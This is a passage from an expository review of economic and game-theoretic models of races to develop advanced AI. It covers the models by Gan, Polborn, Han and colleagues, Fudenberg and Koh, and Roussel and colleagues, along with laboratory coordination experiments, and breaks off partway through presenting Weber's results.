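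In this model, the racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. If speed no longer improved a lab's odds of winning the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent even without a rule. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Competition for the prize and disregard for the danger strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores most of the harm it causes needs only a small private gain to justify going faster.

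These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure the industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The prize would therefore have to contribute 7.5 points to explain such a race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, instead of 65.

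### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Gan's model, as in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors mean more racing. Two labs would use 11 per cent of their computing power for research, three would use 50 per cent, and four would use 95 per cent, the most the model allows. These figures assume that adding a lab does not change the total danger at any given research share. If each lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more enter, though the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

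A year before the joint paper, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In its model, looser restrictions make a technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point the technology destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the most reckless player, so anyone more careful gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of recklessness. The lowest level they can sustain depends on the player who values winning most. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, and it becomes the only one if a small advantage is decisive enough, even when every player fears the catastrophe far more than it wants to win.

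With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. The gain from being slightly more reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten. Two rivals are therefore the worst case if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn's condition for equilibrium implies that a third player lowers recklessness only if the most eager player values the prize at less than that loss. If the prize is larger, a third player makes things worse here too.

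The disagreement matters for plans to merge companies and for partial agreements. If Polborn's 2025 model describes AI, merging ten developers into two could raise the risk, and only a merger into one or an agreement between the two would remove the competition. When danger depends on the most reckless developer, nine developers slowing down without the tenth does not improve safety, whereas in Gan's model every lab that slows down removes some danger.

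### When private and shared interests conflict

All these models assume that speed is dangerous enough to regret. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when this assumption holds. In their race, developers need a certain number of rounds to reach the goal and choose SAFE or UNSAFE in each. A developer that chooses SAFE bears a cost and advances at speed 1. One that chooses UNSAFE bears no cost and advances at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Each round brings a small benefit from intermediate products, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. The first to finish gets a large prize, or half of it in a tie. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets only the benefit from the intermediate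 products.

In a short race the prize is so large that the other benefits and costs hardly matter. If two safe developers get 1 each, then two unsafe ones get *s*(1 − *p*) each. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe one gets 2*s*(1 − *p*) and the safe one gets almost nothing. The table shows the result when unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What kind of game it is |
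|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Both gain by being unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Assurance game, safe if 82% sure of the rival |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Assurance game, safe if 18% sure of the rival |

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 virtual developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Below a risk of 33 per cent, the developers become unsafe and earn more that way. Above 78 per cent, they become safe and earn more that way. Between these values, copying leads to unsafe development even though everyone would earn more by being safe. The general boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). They concluded that a rule against unsafe development helps between the two boundaries, does harm below them and has no effect above them.

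The middle zone is a prisoner's dilemma below 1 − 1/(2*s*), here 67 per cent, and an assurance game above it. In the assurance game, a joint switch to safety would hold without enforcement. An industry could move from the first game to the second simply because its technology became more dangerous to its owners.

Adding competitors widens the zone of conflict until the safe zone above it disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. In a much longer race, by contrast, safe developers dominate because the prize matters less than the income earned along the way. A zone of conflict remains, but developers in it are more cautious than their collective interest requires.

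Collective interest here means the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues found that their results for short races also hold when the racers share the setbacks among themselves, but those setbacks don't include harm to the public. A technology with a 20 per cent chance of ruining bystanders could therefore fall in the zone where speed is counted as the better collective outcome. The zone's boundaries can't settle how much risk a society should accept, though they do show when developers would welcome a rule for their own sake.

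Some of the simulated developers also played SAFE at first and then copied the rival's last move. This strategy could sustain cooperation in the repeated game between A and B, but it made no difference in the short race. Repetition helps only if retaliation can reduce the gain that motivated the cheating. In this model, once an unsafe developer has taken the lead, retaliation lowers its income from intermediate products, but it still gets the whole prize.

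### How a believed race becomes a real one

In the simulations, the prize is worth 10,000 and the intermediate benefit is 4 a round. Over 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round and outweighs everything else, so developers race. Over a million rounds, it averages 0.01 a round, and they have little reason to hurry. If developers believe the goal is 100 rounds away when it is a million away, they will cut corners. Han and colleagues did not model such mistakes, but they noted that rhetoric about the race and how near AGI is might strongly influence the race's course.

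Beliefs about rivals can also be self-fulfilling, as they are among corrupt officials. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is in a country's interest whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Askell and colleagues gave a similar warning about companies. They analysed developers as if profit were their only motive, but they doubted that this was accurate and thought that treating companies this way could make it true.

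False beliefs about rivals can affect whether a side races in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race anyway. Developers who misjudge how close the goal is may also be mistaken about which game they are in.

### A voluntary promise with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a follow-up model in which two developers can make a binding agreement before the race to play SAFE throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Developers who refuse can race without penalty, but those who sign and then play UNSAFE lose speed.

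The population can contain five kinds of developer. Some sign and keep their word but don't punish partners who cheat, some sign and then cheat, and some refuse to sign and race openly. Others never sign but act safely anyway. The most important kind signs, keeps its word, punishes a partner who cheats, and races if the other side won't sign.

The table for the 60 per cent risk shows why this last kind does well. Two signatories who keep their word get 1 each. If one developer refuses, both race and get 0.6 each. The refuser can't exploit anyone, so all it gains by staying out is avoiding the small deduction from its payoff for committing. At a risk of 20 per cent, two developers who race get 1.2 each and two who sign get 1 each, so nobody wants to sign. Developers can therefore sign when the risk is high and race when it is low, without a regulator who knows the true risk.

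Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with having no rule and with a blanket rule that punishes every unsafe developer. In the zone of conflict, where developers left to themselves become unsafe, it does better than no rule and, in much of the zone, better than a weak blanket rule. It also does better than the blanket rule when the risk is low, because strong penalties for everyone suppress fast development that would have benefited all the racers. When the risk is so high that developers are safe anyway, the arrangement makes no difference.

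The results depend on who imposes the penalty and how strong it is. In one version, the partner who kept the promise imposes it and loses some speed by doing so. An unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 and a safe one at 1. If punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, the cheat falls to 0.5 and the punisher to 0.7, so the cheat is now slower. If it slows each of them by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat still moves at 0.5. This fits the finding that cheats persist when punishment is inefficient. In the other version, an outside institution imposes the penalty, so the honest developer loses no speed. The results are similar, although a penalty of 0.5 works less well in the zone of conflict than a penalty of 1.

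Signing is therefore voluntary, but those who sign must comply, unlike with a public promise that nobody can enforce. The model also assumes that the enforcer detects cheating. It isn't obvious how one AI company could slow another down on its own. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation or using legal contracts, but enforcing a contract requires a court, which is an outside authority.

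They also studied only pairs of developers, though they expected the same pattern in larger groups. With ten developers, a promise that lapses whenever anyone refuses gives each developer a veto. If the promise stays in force among those who signed, the signers are again exposed to anyone who did not. If the danger falls mainly on the public, open refusal is no longer harmless at low risks, and the advantage over a blanket rule there disappears.

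### Who can weaken which mechanism

These models describe six things that keep a race going, and they differ in who could do something about them.

| What keeps the race going | One developer | A group of developers | An outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief that rivals will race, or that the finish is near | Can show restraint and avoid exaggeration | Can make conditional promises | Can verify conduct |
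| Hostility to a rival's success | Can reduce its own | Can share technology or join projects | Has little direct influence |
| The prize for being first | Can do very little | Can share the prize or the findings | Can tax it or subsidize a leader |
| The number of rivals | Can only withdraw | Can merge | Can permit mergers or limit entry |
| Danger that falls on others | Can reduce only its own part | Can agree on a limit | Can impose liability or a common rule |
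| The gain from breaking an agreement | Can do nothing about its rivals' gain | Can punish, if it has the means | Can fine or stop the cheat |

A developer acting alone has the most influence over its rivals' beliefs. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. The labs in Gan's model respond less reliably. If the race starts out equal and one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps if it loses, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true, with three the prize must be more than 3 times what a losing lab keeps, and with four more than 8 times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up.

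A larger sacrifice has a clearer effect in Gan's three-lab example. If one lab almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop is only 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The lone lab would also give up nearly all its chance of the prize, so this would hardly be a cautious step for its managers.

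A group can reduce the reward for winning. One way is a windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this to the model of Armstrong and colleagues and finds that when there is no clear leader, such a promise can in theory produce complete safety and raise every firm's expected payoff. A company that will share in a rival's profits has less reason to fear the rival's success, which lowers enmity. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, and *µ* = 2, the risk falls to zero once enmity is 0.4 or less. Companies have to make the promise early, because a company that expects to win has less to gain from sharing.

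Developers could also publish everything they learn about improving AI capabilities. In Gan's model, this removes both the reward for speed and labs' neglect of the danger they share, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research moves them all forward together. But it works only if labs publish everything immediately, since a lab that waits six months keeps a six-month lead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

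A group needs an outside authority when it can't punish a member who cheats, or when most of the danger falls on people outside the group. Liability and regulation exist partly to address harms to outsiders. Askell and colleagues gave facial recognition as an example. Microsoft had asked for rules requiring companies to invest in safeguards against its misuse. If one company pays for these safeguards on its own, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

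Governments have options besides prohibition. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can in theory produce any desired level of safety, because a developer with a big lead can be careful and still win. This agrees with the rule in *Racing to the Precipice* that the leader's safety rises with its lead. However, the government would have to choose the right company and accept the resulting concentration of power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examined mergers, limits on resources, ways to make commitments credible, and a cautious public project, and found that each could help under some conditions. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few competitors they can also make it safer, so a limit on computing power could do harm in a concentrated industry.

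Most of the factors that Askell and colleagues said favour cooperation match this sorting. A smaller advantage from exploiting a cooperative rival corresponds to a less decisive prize, and small losses from cooperating alone to a promise that lapses if others refuse. Large gains from cooperating together resemble sharing the windfall. Companies can start two of the four strategies they proposed alone, namely correcting misconceptions about AI development and opening their work to oversight. Joint work on research problems requires partners, and someone has to provide the incentives to meet safety standards.

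Heavy shared losses are on the list, but they don't always encourage cooperation. They do if a company can make them less likely by its own restraint, but they don't affect its decision if it expects the same disaster whatever it does. The list also omits the number of competitors, whose effect differs between models.

Several of these models give developers little opportunity to build trust. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, and in Gan's model, labs fix their research shares for the whole takeoff, so nobody can slow down a little, see what a rival does and then decide whether to continue. A developer acting alone in such a race must either make a large sacrifice or make none.

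## A model of when two rivals can slow down without a government

A developer that can watch its rival and change speed at any time can slow down a little, rather than making a large sacrifice or none. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled such a race between two firms. It appeared in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, and asked whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government. Many people in the industry doubted that they could. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

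### How the race works

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for half a unit of time gains 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.

A safety threshold also rises, at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. It represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, and neither firm can affect it. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is either constant or rises with the distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because existing systems remain above the threshold until it reaches them. In the model, pacing means advancing along the threshold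 at speed *g*.

Each firm earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's, until a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Here *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress harms it. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability raises its own profit by 22 per cent and cuts its rival's by 10 per cent. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profit at a rate *r*.

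### When slowing down pays

The hazard usually rises during a race, which makes it hard to compare with other quantities. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the real one.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − *g*, and its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Both are better off pacing if the effective hazard is higher than this gain in profit growth. If a leader's rival will race whatever happens, the rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down. A leader that slows down therefore gives up the full return on its own progress, (1 − *g*)*α*, and is better off only if the effective hazard is higher than that. These two values are the cutoffs in the main theorem.

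| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not universal racing |

The middle zone is an assurance game. Its width is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it exists only because each firm's progress harms the other.

The table contains no prisoner's dilemma. Whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, joint pacing is an equilibrium, because if one firm speeds up, the other responds immediately. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing. People outside the firms may still face a disaster that they would pay to avoid, since the firms count only their own lost profits.

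In this model, firms can slow down without a contract, because each only has to watch the other and respond. This could matter because antitrust law might condemn a pause that competitors openly agree on, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has pointed out.

### A leader that goes first

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle zone with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9, between the two cutoffs.

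Suppose first that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. Per unit of a firm's current profit rate, joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.3448. Each firm would be 16 per cent better off if both paced, yet racing is also an equilibrium. Racing carries about an 80 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, but profit-seeking firms can still choose it because, at a discount rate of 3, a dollar earned one unit of time later is worth only 5 cents to them.

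Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20 against its rival's 0.10, and is on the threshold. If the leader paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Whether the slowdown was worthwhile depends on what happens after that.

| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Races throughout | 0.3448 |
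| Paces until the rival is level, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.370 |

A leader that expects its rival to race throughout will also race, because a temporary slowdown gives away its lead in return for a short period of safety. The rival reasons similarly, so both keep racing. But the same slowdown benefits the leader if the rival will slow down in response. The leader's first step is the same in the second and third rows, and only the rival's later conduct differs.

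The rival also behaves the same way in both cases for the first 0.2 units of time. It races until it catches up with the leader, because slowing down earlier would prolong the leader's wait and make the leader less willing to slow down at all. The leader therefore can't tell from the rival's behavior during this period whether the slowdown will succeed. Outsiders could also mistake the rival's racing after the leader slows for proof that unilateral restraint has failed.

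The firms in the model know each other's strategies. A real leader would be unsure of its rival's, but the same payoffs determine how confident it would need to be. With a lead of 0.10, the leader loses 1.5 per cent of the value of racing if its attempt to slow down fails and gains 7 per cent if it succeeds. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that its rival will pace once the two are level. The required confidence rises quickly with the size of the lead.

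| Leader's lead | Value if the rival never paces | Value if the rival paces once level | Confidence needed to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.342 | 0.383 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.370 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.337 | 0.353 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.344 | Slowing never pays |

A larger lead takes longer to close, and the leader gives up more profit in the meantime. With a lead of 0.30, immediate pacing is no better than endless racing, even if the rival is certain to respond.

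If the firms are level, one gains much less by slowing down first. The danger depends only on the frontier, so a firm that slows down while its equal races falls behind without making anyone safer. If it paced for 0.2 units of time and then raced again, it would get about 0.30, a loss of 14 per cent. Level firms therefore have to switch at almost the same moment, or the one that gets ahead has to wait for the other, though a firm with a small lead can start alone. In this model, whether gradual change can work depends partly on the competitors' positions when they try it.

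Whether the firms slow down also depends on how far the frontier is already above the threshold. If safety is far behind, waiting for it to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, so the firms keep racing even when each would respond to the other's restraint. In the example, this happens to two level firms once the frontier is about 0.65 above the threshold. It would take them 1.3 units of racing to get that far, and they would have only a 7 per cent chance of avoiding disaster in that time.

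### What makes racing less attractive

Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Safety progress has a surprisingly large effect. If *g* alone rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the effective hazard falls from 0.90 to 0.62, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. But the upper cutoff falls further, from 1.0 to 0.6. The hazard now exceeds the cutoff, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, even without a promise from either firm.

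If *g* rises only to 0.6, the effective hazard is 0.77, which is below the upper cutoff of 0.8, so both equilibria remain and the firms may still race. If the hazard rises slowly enough with distance from the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed.

Patience helps because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards later in a race. However, they could also cooperate in ways that are bad for everyone else. When the discount rate and a constant hazard add up to less than *α*, the firms can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. Each holds back during the other's turn because it will get its own, and if either breaks the pattern, both race forever. Taking turns pushes the frontier above the threshold, which exposes the public to a disaster that pacing would have avoided.

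### Models that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see the other's capability. But AI companies can use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. The model becomes visible to the rival, earns profit and creates danger only when the firm deploys it.

The lag lets a firm cheat by racing for *L* units of time before its pacing rival notices, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms now move at full speed. The main result applies to hazards that have a ceiling, so the table below uses a constant hazard of 0.9 instead of the rising one. The cutoffs and the values of joint pacing and racing stay the same.

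| Lag | Secret lead | Value of cheating | Value of pacing | Can pacing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.3996 | 0.400 | Yes, barely |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.403 | 0.400 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 | No |

The longest lag that still allows pacing is about 0.61. At longer lags, both firms would prefer joint pacing, but each would gain by breaking it, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger.

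Transparency is therefore an incremental step that can change which outcomes are possible. A company can let outsiders see its internal models without slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, track a company's research from inside. But as with the ten developers and their thresholds, the benefit can arrive all at once. Shortening the lag from 1.0 to 0.7 changes nothing, but shortening it further to 0.6 makes pacing possible.

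It makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Two evenly matched firms can both keep racing whatever the lag, because neither can lower the frontier alone. Openness by one firm is also not enough. Its rival could be confident of detecting cheating, but the open firm still could not see what the rival was doing.

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the race was riskier when teams knew their rivals' capabilities, but teams had no chance to respond if a rival stopped holding back.

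In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a firm that stops development can never restart, and the danger ends only when both firms have stopped. Each firm wants both to stop but would rather not stop first. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may race until disaster, but if it travels fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

That result assumes both firms are sure their rival is rational. If each suspects that the other might never stop, faster detection reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, because its rival learns of it sooner, but it also makes it more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, shortening the detection delay can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and shortening it further can restore it. Transparency is probably safer as a first step if companies can easily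 resume work.

The lag that an agreement can tolerate may also shrink over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms' top speed never changes, so a lag that is short enough today will always be short enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. In its illustrative calibration, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. After two years of pausing, it would need only 5.74 months because it could use more chips for a secret project, even though neither country's AI had advanced during the pause.

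The leader therefore has less and less time to respond to a secret advance, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter one. For the first 18.9 months in Gan's example, this spending stays below what each country gains from cooperation. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also do verified safety research during the pause, the original 18.9 months rises to 25.5. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, but the mechanism would affect any pause that limits research but lets computing power grow.

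### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. In the example, the leader gains from its sacrifice because its only rival responds. With three firms, two could slow down while the third raced and pushed the frontier above the threshold alone. The model can't show how likely that is, or whether restraint by two firms would encourage the third to slow down or tempt it to race.

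In the model, nobody chooses how fast safety advances. In reality, the companies do much of the research that *g* depends on, and a company that slows its capabilities work could move people and computing power into safety. That would make pacing more attractive than it is in the model. But a racing company could also neglect safety work and lower *g* for both companies.

The model assumes that the firms know *α*, *β*, *g*, the hazard and the position of the threshold exactly, which no AI developer does. If one company believes that the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3, the second thinks racing is better for both of them and has no reason to slow down when the first does. The model leaves out this kind of disagreement, which may be the most important obstacle to pacing in practice.

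In the model, a disaster ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. A company whose managers also care about their own lives or other people's would lose more, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make pacing easier to sustain. Pacing would be harder to sustain if a disaster mainly hurt the public and left the developers in business.

The theorem identifies the equilibria but does not show how firms would move from one to the other, which is the largest gap for anyone trying to leave a race. Something outside the model has to change the firms' expectations. A public conditional commitment might change them, or a leader might accept a small loss to find out how its rival reacts.

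### Could self-interest lead states to a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues asked a similar question about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed. They argue that it could be in each state's own interest to have a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields.

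There are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against one that pauses. A catastrophe is possible only if the winner raced, and its probability is then 15 per cent. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe does harm *C* to each state. *C* can be many times worse than losing the race, unlike the disaster that ends two firms' profits.

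The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. The second column is for states of equal ability, and the third is for a frontrunner that would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice.

| Cost of a catastrophe, *C* | Equal states | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
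| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For equal states, the cutoffs are 1.6 and 8.9, and the three zones match those in the model of two firms. When the states are unequal, there can also be a zone in which a responsible frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. Reducing the winner's advantage lowers all the cutoffs. With *W* = 0.7, equal states can both pause once *C* reaches 0.8.

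The result depends heavily on what a pause means. In the formulas, a state that pauses keeps competing, but more slowly and with perfect safety. When both states pause, one of them still wins. If the clear frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, the frontrunner still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and its win prevents the catastrophe.

A real moratorium would stop development. A state that stopped alone would lose the race and still face the 15 per cent risk from its rival, so it would do better to race, however large *C* was. The zone in which states pause whatever their rival does would therefore disappear. Self-interest could still support a joint moratorium, but only if each state was confident that the other would stop.

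Roussel and colleagues also argue that the conditions for a moratorium are becoming more likely, because people increasingly see a loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments created afterwards. This is good evidence of growing concern but weak evidence that *C* has passed a cutoff, since a government can fund a safety institute while still believing that it must win. The cutoffs also rise with the winner's advantage, and governments may have come to see that advantage as larger over the same years. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

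The two models differ on which competitor can more easily slow down first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead makes restraint easier because the frontrunner will probably win anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large lead makes restraint harder in the middle zone, because a racing follower is certain to catch a pacing leader, and a leader who is further ahead has more to lose. Which result applies to a real leader depends on whether it could slow down and still expect to finish ahead.

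## Laboratory experiments on leaving a bad equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem doesn't show how players get from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but researchers can watch people try in a laboratory. Most experiments comparing gradual with sudden change use assurance games, and their results don't apply to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why large groups get stuck

The usual test is the weak-link game, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. In Weber (2006), *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, players chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each extra level cost a player 10 cents and paid 20 cents if the whole group reached it. Each player earned 90 cents a round if everyone chose 7 and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

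This is an assurance game, because a player's best reply is 7 when everyone else chooses 7. It corresponds to the hardest case in the threshold model, in which every player waits for all the others. Extra effort is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will match it. If they decide independently, a player has to be 50 per cent sure of one other player, 71 per cent sure of each of two, or 94 per cent sure of each of eleven.

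Weber also collected results from earlier experiments with games of this kind. The table shows what the groups were doing by the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Someone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The largest drop comes when a third player is added. If AI development is an assurance game, a race between two leaders could be much easier to slow than a race between three. But these players could not communicate. Weber cites evidence that talking helps small groups, although large groups still find coordination difficult. The table may therefore understate how well three companies could coordinate if their managers can meet.

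### Raising the stakes slowly

*One Step at a Time* (Asher, Nikolov and Ye, 2015) describes an experiment that tested whether a group does better if its task starts small. In Beijing, 256 people, mostly students, played in 64 groups of four. In each round, a player received 20 points and could either contribute a fixed stake to a group project or keep it. If all four contributed, each got the stake back plus an equal profit. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stakes. This is also an assurance game. Players could not talk, and after each round they learned only whether all four had contributed.

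The three main versions had the same stake from round 7 onwards but reached it differently.

| Version | Groups | Stake in rounds 1–6 | Stake in rounds 7–12 | Success in round 7 | Success in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 18 | 14 | 14 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump | 18 | 2 | 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gradual | 18 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

In two of the 18 sessions, the highest stake was 12. The gap between the gradual version and the high start is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the gradual version and the jump is less certain (p = 0.06). To check whether the gradual groups did well only because they had already earned more, ten more groups faced the high stake from the start but received a larger fee for taking part. These ten groups had a success rate of 30 per cent in round 7, and further analysis also ruled out earnings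 as the explanation.

In the first round, over 90 per cent of players contributed when the stake was 2 points, and about 60 per cent when it was 14. A project needs all four players, so if they decide independently, a contribution rate of 90 per cent gives a success rate of 66 per cent, and a rate of 60 per cent gives only 13 per cent. Yet at either stake, contributing raises a player's expected score whenever the chance that all three others will contribute is above one half. Players probably expected others to be more willing to risk 2 points than 14, which made them more willing to contribute themselves at the lower stake.

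When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of players who contributed fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40, because one member too nervous to contribute was enough to make a project fail.

All four players faced the same small step at the same moment, so this form of gradual change differs from one company going first. The experiment therefore supports a joint agreement whose demands grow over time, but it doesn't test unilateral restraint. It also shows more about how to avoid a bad equilibrium than how to leave one. After a failed round, fewer than 20 per cent of groups succeeded in the next, and often none did.

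The confidence players built up didn't last when their partners changed. In a second stage, the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups, which played at the high stake. At first, 86 per cent of those from the gradual version contributed, against 74 per cent of the others, but the difference disappeared by the second round. Companies that learn to trust each other through small steps might have to start again when a new competitor arrives.

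Players also did not know the later stakes, whereas parties to a phased agreement usually know them in advance. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments know that they will have to raise each target in the next five-year period, which gives them a reason to start low. Companies would have the same reason if this year's testing pledge became next year's minimum. A few might refuse an easy first step because they expected harder ones to follow.

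The researchers ran the experiment in 2010 and registered it publicly in 2015, so the registration can't show that they chose their analysis before seeing the results. However, the main difference is large enough to see without complicated analysis.

### Adding members one at a time

Weber kept the payoffs the same and increased the number of players instead. His 204 students played in 17 sessions of 12. In five sessions, all 12 played from the start. In the others, two began alone and the rest joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. The newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round in nine of these sessions, but not in the other three.

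The table gives the lowest effort in each session in the fourth round with all 12 players.

| Version | Sessions | Lowest effort in each session |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve players from the start | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers knew the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grown, newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

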